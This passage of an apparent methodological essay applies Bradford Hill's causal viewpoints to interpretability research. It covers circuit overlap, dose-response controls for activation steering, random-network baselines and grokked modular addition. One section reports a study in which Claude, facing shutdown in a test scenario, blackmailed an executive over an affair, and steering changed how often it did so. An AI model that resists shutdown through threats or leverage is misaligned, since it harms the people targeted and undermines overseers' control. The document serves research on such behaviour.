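Part of the first result follows from the size of the units. Ten per cent of Gemma 2 2B's components is 24, and its addition circuit under EAP-IG consisted of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Circuits like this can hardly differ between tasks, and ablating almost every MLP block must leave little of the model working. They also can't have a properly matched random control, because only two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit. But the gap was just as small in the Llama and Qwen models (−0.6 to 2.7 points), where two tasks' circuits shared only about half of their components.

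The RelP average of 5.4 points is also misleading, because it comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, at about 13 points each. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1. Their circuits did only slightly more damage than random components, so there was little effect that could have been specific. The two methods also selected different components for the same task. Their circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

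Li and Subramani then split each pair of component circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each circuit. If the core merely supports all tasks, the exclusive components might contain each task's own mechanism. This was true only of addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For each of the other tasks, ablating its exclusive components reduced accuracy elsewhere at least as much as on the task itself.

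Each prompt's circuit contained a tenth of all MLP neurons, or more than 20,000, whether or not the model used that many. The low reuse of neurons may therefore be partly due to large numbers of unimportant neurons that differ from prompt to prompt. The neurons that did recur had a necessity of about 0.5, so they mattered a good deal.

Differences in circuit size could also have produced the neuron gap, since removing a larger circuit does more damage. In Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG, the circuit for hard science questions had about 170 neurons and the one for colour questions had about 6,900. But the small circuit still did the most damage to its own task. For the science and colour tasks, removing the task's own circuit eliminated 55 to 72% of the model's accuracy, while removing another task's circuit eliminated 26 to 31%. Size alone can't explain that difference for the hard science questions.

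The Mary-and-John task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. GPT-2 small performs this task mainly with attention heads, which a circuit made only of MLP neurons can't include. Li and Subramani found evidence of another reason when they repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across Mary-and-John prompts did no harm, but ablating each prompt's own most important features made the correct name far less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name vary from prompt to prompt.

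Features otherwise behaved much like neurons. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, although the feature circuits had about a tenth as many units. The contrast between components and neurons remained when mean ablation replaced zero ablation, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. The contrast depended somewhat on the cutoff. When prompt circuits included the top 30% of neurons, the neuron gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

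None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks required several steps or a long answer. Li and Subramani acknowledge that a larger model might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. They also didn't directly test a circuit like the one Wang and colleagues traced by hand, which has no MLP blocks.

### Do shared components refute a circuit claim?

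Suppose a name-choosing circuit turns out to matter just as much for addition. Ablating it still changes which name the model chooses, and the circuit is still necessary for that behaviour under that ablation. Similarly, milk did spread typhoid, even though it also spread diphtheria. But the circuit is not dedicated to choosing names, and a researcher who ablates it to remove that behaviour will also do a lot of damage to the model's addition.

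It is harder to decide whether the circuit is part of the mechanism. *The Neuroscience Lens* compares a general bottleneck to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line isn't part of any particular manufacturing process. A lathe that the factory uses for several products, however, is part of how each one is made.

One of the components Li and Subramani examined looks more like the lathe. Seventeen components in Llama-3.2-3B belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and three of them were attention heads. One, in layer 4, attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another, in layer 15, directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the logical values in true-or-false expressions, and 47% to the names in Mary-and-John sentences. Someone who had studied only addition might have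 called it a digit head. That description would have been too narrow, though the head could still contribute to addition. However, these results show only where the heads attend, and Li and Subramani did not test what each head contributes on its own.

Patching can help to distinguish components that carry information specific to a task from those that provide general support. If the two prompts differ only in the relevant name, any general support from a head should be much the same in both, so a changed answer suggests that the head carries information about the name. Zero ablation removes both the general support and the specific information, so it can't distinguish them. Li and Subramani used mean ablation with replacement values from altered prompts for the task under test, which should have preserved some of the general support. The component gaps were still small, which is some evidence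 that the shared components also carry information about each task.

Other researchers have taken shared components as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues, in which the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. This could mean that both tasks involve the same kind of copying, but Li and Subramani found overlap even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious step in common. The overlap would be better evidence for a shared algorithm if the same heads were missing from the circuits of tasks that don't need copying.

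Finding that other tasks use the same circuit therefore usually narrows the claim about what the circuit does. It comes close to refuting the claim if ablating the circuit harms its own task no more than other tasks, ablating random components of the same size and type does equal damage, and patching gives no sign that the circuit carries information the task needs. Together, these results would show only that the network needs a certain number of working components.

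### Steering and unrelated abilities

Li and Subramani caution that their results apply less directly to steering, which shifts activations along a direction instead of removing whole components. A direction can be more selective than an attention head, but researchers add it to the residual stream, which every later component can read. *The Neuroscience Lens* warns that some steering effects appear only at strengths that also degrade unrelated abilities.

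We can adapt the table of circuits and tasks by replacing each circuit with a steering direction. The natural control is a random direction of the same length. Suppose adding a "refusal" direction raises a model's refusal rate from 5% to 90% but lowers its arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 50%. If the random direction also lowers accuracy to 50% but leaves refusals at 5%, the loss in accuracy probably comes from the size of the added vector, while the refusals come from its direction. If the random direction leaves accuracy at 80%, the refusal direction itself must be interfering with arithmetic, perhaps because it mixes several concepts.

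The researcher should measure the effects on refusal and arithmetic at the same dose, because side effects can grow with the dose. A report that shows refusal at a high dose and intact arithmetic at a low one has not shown that any single dose causes refusal while leaving arithmetic intact. The arithmetic questions should also be ones the model would normally answer, since a model that refuses everything will fail an arithmetic test even if it can still add.

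## Dose-response: what a graded effect of steering or ablation shows

Strengthening an intervention usually increases its side effects and, if it acts on a real cause, often increases the intended effect too. Hill's fifth viewpoint, the biological gradient or dose-response curve, concerns the intended effect. Epidemiologists have used it mainly as evidence against confounding. A researcher who sets the dose herself doesn't need it for that, but she can use it to check whether she has changed one behaviour or merely damaged the model.

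### Cigarettes, coffee and birth order

Hill's example was lung cancer among doctors:

| Cigarettes a day | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Ratio to non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 |

Hill described the rise in lung cancer deaths with daily smoking as linear, and the figures fit that description. At the midpoints of the two lower ranges, 7.5 and 19.5 cigarettes a day, each daily cigarette is associated with about 0.067 extra deaths per 1,000. The heaviest smokers would lie on the same line if they averaged about 33 a day. Hill thought this linear rise added a great deal to the simpler fact that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers. If light smokers had died more often than heavy ones, he would have needed a more complicated causal explanation, but he would not necessarily have abandoned the causal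 claim.

A confounder can also produce a gradient. Rothman and Greenland point out that Down syndrome is more common among later-born children, but birth order doesn't cause it. Mothers of later children tend to be older, and the risk rises with the mother's age. *GRADE guidance 38* (Murad, Verbeek and colleagues, 2023) adds the example of coffee and pancreatic cancer. In one study, the risk ratio was 2.1 for people who drank one or two cups a day, 2.8 for three or four, and 3.2 for five or more, but studies that followed people over time found no causal link. Murad and colleagues attribute this gradient to smoking, which is associated with coffee drinking and has its own gradient. But they put smoking's risk ratio at 2.1 even for 40 cigarettes a day, and by Cornfield's argument a confounder can't produce a ratio larger than its own, so chance or some other flaw must also have contributed.

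Some real causes show no gradient. Rothman and Greenland cite the drug DES, whose link with vaginal cancer shows a single jump, perhaps because every dose doctors gave was high enough for the full effect. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites inhaled corticosteroids, which improve lung function in asthma without a clear dose-response relationship. It also argues that each pair of doses is a separate causal contrast. Hill's four groups give three contrasts between neighbouring groups, and bias could distort any of them. A claim about the whole curve therefore needs more assumptions than a claim that heavy smoking is worse than none.

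Shimonovich and colleagues doubt that a gradient is strong evidence of causation, and they question GRADE's practice of raising the rating of non-randomised studies that find one. GRADE's stated reason was that a gradient makes confounding less likely. Murad and colleagues have since conceded that it does not, but they kept a weaker form of the rule. Reviewers must first judge whether confounding could have produced the gradient, and may then raise the rating by at most one level. There is still disagreement about what a gradient adds once reviewers have dealt with confounding. Murad and colleagues think it increases confidence that some effect exists, though not that the effect is large. This seems reasonable, because an error at a single dose would rarely produce an orderly series, but it is a much weaker argument than Hill's.

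A dose-response curve is most useful when rival explanations predict different curves. Women who took oestrogen had more diagnoses of endometrial cancer, and two researchers proposed that the hormone only caused bleeding, which led doctors to find cancers that were already there. On that theory, the excess should be greatest soon after women start treatment. If oestrogen causes the cancer, the risk should rise with longer use. Rothman and Greenland report that the association was equally strong in long-term and short-term users, and they consider the bleeding theory refuted for all but a small fraction of cases. (An equal association isn't the rise that the causal theory predicted either.)

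### Setting the dose in a network

In steering, the dose is the strength α in h + αv. For a partial ablation with replacement value r, the researcher sets the activation h to

(1 − α)·h + α·r

and raises α from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which is full ablation. GRADE's rule for gradients is meant for non-randomised studies, so by its logic a gradient would add little to an experiment in which the researcher sets the dose herself.

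There is another reason not to be too impressed by a gradient here. A network's scores change continuously with its activations. If M is a score such as the logit difference and g is its rate of change with respect to the activation, then for small doses

M(h + αv) ≈ M(h) + α·(g·v)

Doubling a small dose doubles its effect for almost any direction, including one chosen at random, although a random direction usually gives a much shallower slope. This linearity at small doses follows from the way networks compute, whereas Hill's straight line for smoking was an empirical discovery.

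A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes. Suppose a model switches its answer to each of ten prompts at a different dose. Accuracy across the ten rises in small steps, even though each switch is abrupt.

Hill said that in industry it was often difficult to obtain a satisfactory measure of exposure. In a network, the steering strength α is known exactly, but it is hard to compare across experiments because the dose also depends on the vector's length. A vector of length 5 at a strength of 2 is the same intervention as a vector of length 1 in the same direction at a strength of 10. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites a finding by Soo and colleagues that strengths below 50 changed behaviour while preserving abilities, but 50 would be a different dose with vectors of a different length.

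Scaling the dose to the size of the activations doesn't fully solve this. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model as at layer 22, because typical activations were that much larger (about 188 against 75). The output at layer 24 became incoherent. The added vectors seem to have been the same size relative to the activations at both layers, so equal relative doses weren't equally safe. Reports should give the length of the added vector, the typical length of the activations and the layer.

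### How damage can produce a smooth curve

The main alternative to a specific effect is that larger interventions do more general damage. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models ordinary activations as lying on a curved surface within the space of possible activations. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so a large dose takes it off the surface, where later layers decode it less reliably. The score for the target behaviour then reflects both the movement along the steering direction and the growing damage. Curves that combine these two effects matched the measured scores well, which makes the account credible, but a flexible curve might fit even if activations did not lie on such a surface.

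Damage can move a behavioural score even if the direction has nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with 10% of false statements, and steering makes a share d of its answers random, half of them "yes". The rate of agreement becomes

10% × (1 − d) + 50% × d

which climbs smoothly from 10% to 50% as the dose increases. A researcher could easily mistake this for the effect of an "agreement" direction.

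Steering in the opposite direction helps to separate the two explanations. Adding v and subtracting it move the activation equally far, so they should do roughly similar damage, while subtracting a real agreement direction should make the model agree less often. Suppose another model agrees 30% of the time without steering, 70% at a dose of +4 and 20% at −4. Half the difference between the steered rates is 25 points, which is the part of the effect that depends on the sign of the dose. The average of the steered rates is 45%, 15 points above the unsteered rate. Those 15 points estimate the effect of any push of that size, but only roughly, because damage needn't be exactly symmetrical and a rate can't go below zero.

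### A random direction of equal length

The more common control, a random direction of equal length, is more informative across a range of doses. In these invented figures, the unrelated task is arithmetic:

| Dose | Agreement, claimed direction | Agreement, random direction | Arithmetic, claimed direction | Arithmetic, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
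| 2 | 45% | 12% | 79% | 79% |
| 4 | 70% | 20% | 70% | 72% |
| 8 | 65% | 45% | 30% | 35% |

At a dose of 2, the claimed direction raises agreement by 35 points and the random one by 2, while the arithmetic score drops by one point. General damage can't explain that rise in agreement. At a dose of 8, the claimed direction raises agreement by 55 points, but the random one raises it by 35 and the arithmetic score collapses. Someone who tested only the highest dose would report a larger effect from much weaker evidence.

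One random direction isn't enough, because it might happen to help or harm the behaviour. The researcher should test many and report the spread of their effects. Even many random directions are a lenient control, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction usually has a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero with any particular direction, so it may largely miss the directions that later components read. A vector of the same length for an irrelevant concept, such as sandwiches, could do more damage.

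*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore used stricter controls as well. It tested contrastive activation addition, in which the steering vector is the average difference between activations on examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not. It compared the real vectors with three controls: one of equal length, one computed after shuffling the labels on the examples, and one that changed the model's output on other material by the same amount, as measured by KL divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are). The last control tests the rival explanation most directly, because it matches the size of the disturbance instead of the length of the vector. The real vectors substantially outperformed all three controls.

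### The sigmoidal curve

Pharmacologists often summarise a dose-response relationship with an S-shaped curve known as the Hill equation. It is named after the physiologist A. V. Hill, who published it in 1910 for the binding of oxygen to haemoglobin, and has nothing to do with Austin Bradford Hill. Mechanistic Validity, the online guide to circuit claims, proposes it for steering and ablation:

E(α) = E_max × αⁿ / (αⁿ + α₅₀ⁿ)

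E_max is the largest effect any dose can produce, α₅₀ is the dose that produces half of it, and n sets the steepness of the curve. Raising the effect from 10% to 90% of the maximum takes 81 times the dose if n is 1, 9 times if n is 2, and 3 times if n is 4.

The curve distinguishes potency, which is how small a dose is needed to reach half the maximum effect, from efficacy, which is how large the effect can become. Suppose steering along a direction in a chatbot has E_max = 80 points, α₅₀ = 2 and n = 1, so a dose of 2 has an effect of 40 points. When the same model works as an agent, that dose has an effect of only 20 points. This one measurement can't show whether steering is less potent in the agent (E_max still 80, α₅₀ = 6) or less efficacious (E_max = 40, α₅₀ still 2). Raising the dose to 18 gives 72 points in the chatbot and, in the agent, 60 if potency is lower or 36 if efficacy is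 lower. A larger dose can therefore mostly make up for lower potency, but not for lower efficacy.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) makes this argument about real models. A straight line did not fit its dose-response data, so the ratio between the effects in two settings depended on the dose. The ratio also becomes uninformative once an effect nears its ceiling. The paper instead measures how far one curve is shifted from the other along the dose axis. In the example, this shift would show that a less potent direction needs three times the dose.

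The equation is only a convenient description of a network's response. When n is above 1, its curve starts out flat, whereas a network's logit difference normally begins to change in proportion to the dose. The equation also has three parameters, so five doses leave little information for checking the fit. Murad and colleagues make a similar point about the painkiller rofecoxib. Its risk ratio for heart problems was 1.33 at 25 mg or less a day and 2.19 at higher doses, but two dose groups can't establish the shape of the curve. Extra doses are much easier to test in a network than in a drug trial, so researchers have little excuse for testing only a few.

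### Between the first effect and the first side effect

A drug's therapeutic window is the range of doses that help without doing unacceptable harm. For steering, the equivalent range runs from the lowest dose with the intended effect to the lowest dose with an unacceptable side effect. In the table above, if a researcher requires agreement to rise by at least 10 points and allows arithmetic to fall by up to 5, the usable range starts at a dose of 1 and ends somewhere between 2 and 4.

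She should choose these limits before the sweep. If the range starts at the first detectable effect, its starting point depends on how many prompts she runs, because with enough prompts even a tiny effect becomes detectable. Likewise, a larger arithmetic test would make the side effects appear to begin earlier in the sweep.

Mechanistic Validity also proposes a selectivity ratio, the effect on the target task divided by the effect on another task. It illustrates the ratio with invented figures for a direction that improves subject-verb agreement. At a dose of 2, accuracy rises from 62.1% to 69.2%, while perplexity on general text, which measures how badly the model predicts it, rises from 18.4 to 19.1. The guide divides 7.1 by 0.7 and gets about 10, its minimum for a selective drug. But the numerator is in percentage points and the denominator in units of perplexity, so the answer depends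 on how the researcher writes them:

| Change in accuracy | Change in perplexity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 percentage points | 0.7 | 10 |
| 0.071, as a fraction | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 11.4% of its starting value | 3.8% of its starting value | 3 |
| 7.1 percentage points | 0.037, on a logarithmic scale | 190 |

All four rows describe the same experiment. The guide's thresholds don't determine which row to use, because the required ratio is 10 on this page and 3 in Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity*. The ratio is also supposed to apply at the lowest effective dose, which the guide puts at about 1 in this example, not 2.

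A ratio of two doses avoids the problem because the units cancel. In the guide's example, side effects begin at about 5 and the intended effect at about 1, so the ratio is 5 no matter how researchers measure accuracy or perplexity. Researchers could also compare accuracy on two similar tasks, and the guide recommends a related task over an easy one such as arithmetic. A wide range of usable doses shows that a person can use the direction selectively, but neither comparison shows that the model ordinarily uses it.

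The range also depends on which side effects researchers test for. *How Far Can You Steer?* chose a layer, and then the strength that gave the largest gain in behaviour while limiting losses on a protected set of ability tests. Other tests with the same settings showed that some abilities outside the protected set got worse. The gains also didn't always carry over to open-ended writing.

However, damage doesn't have to rise with the dose. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) varied the strength of honesty and compassion steering at layer 32 of Qwen3.6-27B. With uniform steering, higher doses increased cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and a judge rated the responses less coherent. Two methods that shift activations in a more controlled way did not show this pattern. With these methods, cross-entropy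 fell as the dose of compassion rose, though it remained well above that of the aligned model. The range of usable doses therefore depends on both the steering direction and the method.

### Injected thoughts

Researchers have argued over this rival explanation in experiments on whether models can detect changes to their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a team at Anthropic added directions for known concepts to a model's activations and asked it about its internal state. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, answers from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the success rate, unless the researchers measure it again on new trials.

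*Introspection or entropy?* repeated the experiment in open models and found that injection also made "yes" more likely in answer to unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. A curve showing more "yes" answers at higher doses would therefore be weak evidence that a model detects the injection. A general bias towards "yes" can't explain why a model names the right concept, but the injected direction may simply make the word for that concept more likely.

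Mikolaj Hasik found that concept vectors had a stronger effect than random vectors of the same length. So length alone didn't explain the effect, but a concept vector could still push the model towards "yes" without any introspection. The unrelated questions are a better control because they test for the bias that critics suspect.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts. If false positives are reports of an injected thought when there was none, their absence doesn't answer the objection, which is about how injection affects the answers to every question. The finding that no single linear confound could account for detection is more relevant.

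*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) tested whether a model could detect the dose itself. Llama 3.1 8B classified the strength of an injected vector as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. But its ability to detect and name the injected concept collapsed after small changes to the format of the question. The model could be responding to the amount of disturbance without having access to its cause, and we would still expect its reports to vary steadily with the dose.

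### When a larger dose does less

*External Validity* calls for at least five doses and an effect that never falls as the dose rises. The guide's sample figures break this rule: accuracy drops from 71.9% at a dose of 10 to 68.1% at 20, while perplexity rises from 26.7 to 41.2. The obvious explanation is that the higher dose damages the model, but other reversals have different causes.

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a study of directions inside Claude that correspond to emotions. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* reports results from a test in which Claude, playing an email assistant, learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The unsteered model chose blackmail in 22% of cases. Steering towards desperation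 raised this to 72%, and steering towards calm, or away from desperation, reduced it to zero. If steering damaged the model, that could explain the fall, because a confused model may be unable to blackmail anyone, but it would be a poor explanation for the rise, since blackmail takes some competence.

Steering towards anger had a different effect. Moderate steering increased blackmail, but stronger steering reversed the trend because the model exposed the affair publicly, which destroyed its leverage. If the researchers had counted every hostile use of the secret, the curve might have kept rising. The reversal would then be a result of how they scored the responses, and it would be wrong to conclude that anger had stopped influencing the model. An investigator can find this out only by reading the responses at each dose.

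Averages can hide reversals too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* describes earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect. If a vector raises a score on 70% of prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the rest, the average still rises steadily with the dose.

The effect of ablation can reverse as more of a component is removed if the network has a backup. Suppose a Name Mover Head contributes 3 to the logit difference, and a backup adds nothing until that contribution falls below 1, then makes up the full loss. Ablating half of the head's output lowers the total from 3 to 1.5. Ablating 80% leaves 0.6, the backup adds 2.4, and the total returns to 3. A researcher who tested only full ablation would conclude that the head doesn't matter. With a counterweight of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe, the total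 would fall in a straight line.

For a claim about what the model ordinarily does, the most important doses are those that occur without intervention. A researcher can measure how far activations move along v on ordinary prompts and mark that range on her curve. Suppose they vary between −3 and 5, and the behaviour appears only when steering pushes them to 20. The direction can then produce the behaviour, but it probably isn't why the model behaves that way in normal use. In the emotion study, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell, without steering, as a user described taking larger and larger doses of Tylenol. This shows that the directions respond to danger in ordinary text. To connect them to the blackmail, the researchers would also need to know whether steering still changes the blackmail rate when activity stays within the ordinary range.

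## Plausibility, coherence and analogy: when a good story counts as evidence

Plausibility, coherence and analogy concern how well a causal claim fits existing knowledge. They were useful to epidemiologists because biologists had built up much of that knowledge without looking at death rates. A researcher explaining a circuit has much less independent knowledge to draw on, and several experiments show that convincing explanations are easy to produce even for networks that have learned nothing.

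### Three ways for a claim to fit

*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* distinguishes plausibility from coherence. A claim is plausible if you can imagine a mechanism that would have produced the results, and coherent if the results fit established theory, assuming that theory is correct. A claim can be coherent without being plausible. In the eighteenth century, the surgeon Percivall Pott noticed that chimney sweeps often developed scrotal cancer. Hill observed that no biological knowledge at the time supported or refuted the link.

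Hill refused to demand plausibility because it depends on "the biological knowledge of the day". Nobody had identified the substance that gave the nickel refiners cancer, but he doubted that anyone would hesitate to blame the refinery. He didn't require laboratory evidence either, which he counted under coherence. The case against cigarettes was stronger because chemists had isolated substances from the smoke that caused skin cancer in animals. But arsenic causes skin cancer in people, and by 1965 nobody had shown this in any other animal.

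Later critics worried more about having too many explanations than too few. According to *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth held that a predicted relationship is much more convincing than one explained afterwards, because a plausible explanation is easy to find once the result is known. Rothman and Greenland thought judgements of plausibility depend on each researcher's prior beliefs. They also wrote that analogy is "handicapped by the inventive imagination of scientists who can find analogies everywhere", and that at best it suggests hypotheses.

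### Does medicine need a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson gave mechanisms a larger role than Hill had. Under the Russo-Williamson thesis, establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A confounder may explain a correlation, but this is less likely if a mechanism is known. A real mechanism may be too weak to matter, or another may cancel it out, and only a comparison of outcomes will show the net effect.

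Critics point to causes that people discovered without knowing the mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever in a Vienna clinic by making doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime, well before the germ theory of disease. Some defenders reply that his colleagues did not accept his claim, partly because he had no credible mechanism, but this is a weak defence of a rule about what people ought to believe, since he was right about the handwashing. The philosopher Phyllis Illari gives a better reply, that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. But a good enough trial may provide that evidence by itself, and then requiring evidence of a mechanism adds little.

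Reasoning from mechanisms has also seriously misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so drugs that suppress them seemed likely to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took one of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients who took a placebo. This is a good reason not to rely on a mechanism alone, but Russo and Williamson don't recommend doing that either.

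### When the mechanism is the claim

A chemist can test whether tobacco smoke contains carcinogens without studying any smokers, so the result can independently support the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Plausibility doesn't give the same independent support to the claim that a circuit is the mechanism behind a behaviour. If a researcher says that the S-Inhibition Heads steer attention away from the repeated name, this may be a sensible way to choose a name. But she probably proposed the mechanism because it was sensible, so she can't count its plausibility again as further evidence.

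Plausibility can still help with weaker claims. If ablating a head changes an answer, a well-tested account of what the head does is a reason to expect the same effect on new prompts. Some background knowledge is also independent of any particular circuit. For example, a network's design makes some operations easy and others hard, so an explanation that relies on a hard one is less plausible.

Ablation and patching provide the evidence of difference-making that Russo and Williamson require. For the mechanism, a researcher needs evidence she did not use to form her explanation, such as the network's weights or its behaviour on inputs she has not yet examined.

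### Good explanations of random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did something similar with BERT, an older language model. They randomized its weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted this better than chance.

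This is less mysterious than it sounds. A random network still turns the same word into much the same numbers each time, so the information in the words survives and a probe can learn to use it. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a trained network with random copies of itself instead of with guessing:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

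where B is the number of random copies. They tested this on 1,000 review sentences with 20 random copies. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer fails the usual 5% test if even one copy matches it. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers. With probes for parts of speech instead, the middle layers passed, so the test doesn't reject everything.

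Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A larger language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which highlighted words had activated the feature. Features from the random models often scored about as well as those from the trained ones, particularly among the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

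One feature from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes. Its strongest examples all contained that word, but the explanation made it sound like a concept covering nouns for people who train others, units of measurement and certain abbreviations. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few. They conclude that average scores hide this difference, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

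Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used trained networks and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. But one version could still learn a good deal, because it let each direction move until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. A direction that moves this far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point.

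Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss because they knew the true features. They generated activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers can find a good explanation even for a random network, which has learned nothing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a different problem in networks that had learned their task perfectly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to examine every possible circuit.

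Researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answers on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that matched their activations, or 45,543 interpretations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then combines the results with AND. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", then combines the results with OR. For each algorithm, they searched for neurons where swapping activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

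The large numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat. Adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, and XOR has only four input combinations, which don't rule out much. It is more worrying that two different algorithms passed the same causal test. If the intermediate steps are supposed to be ones the network really computes, a perfect score doesn't show which steps those are.

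As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so a more demanding task may leave fewer explanations. Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might not have this problem of multiple explanations. They argue, reasonably, that anyone who thinks the problem disappears should explain why.

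Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not care which explanation is right, as long as the one she uses works for the interventions she plans. Hill's workshop owner was in much the same position. But a claim about the mechanism the network ordinarily uses does depend on which explanation is right.

### Addition on a circle

The best case for trusting a mechanistic explanation comes from a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. Clocks do the same with 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

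They concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network works out the cosine and sine of w(a + b) from those of wa and wb, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which equal 1 when c is correct. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

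For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 37. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 37 scores 5. On frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost the same as 37, but its total over all five frequencies is only 1.4. This is why the network benefits from having several circles.

Some of the evidence came from reading the weights. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. The predicted formula for the scores explained 95% of their variance across every pair and every possible answer.

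Nanda and colleagues then intervened. When they replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the error rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the error. Neither change in error matters in practice, because the original error was about 0.0000002. But removing the ten directions raised the error to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

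They also applied the account to earlier stages of training. The network's error, computed using only the five frequencies, began to fall well before its answers to new pairs suddenly improved. This tested the account, because the earlier stages could have shown no sign of the algorithm until that improvement. It was not a prediction in Cox and Wermuth's strict sense, because the frequencies came from the finished network.

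### Clocks and pizzas

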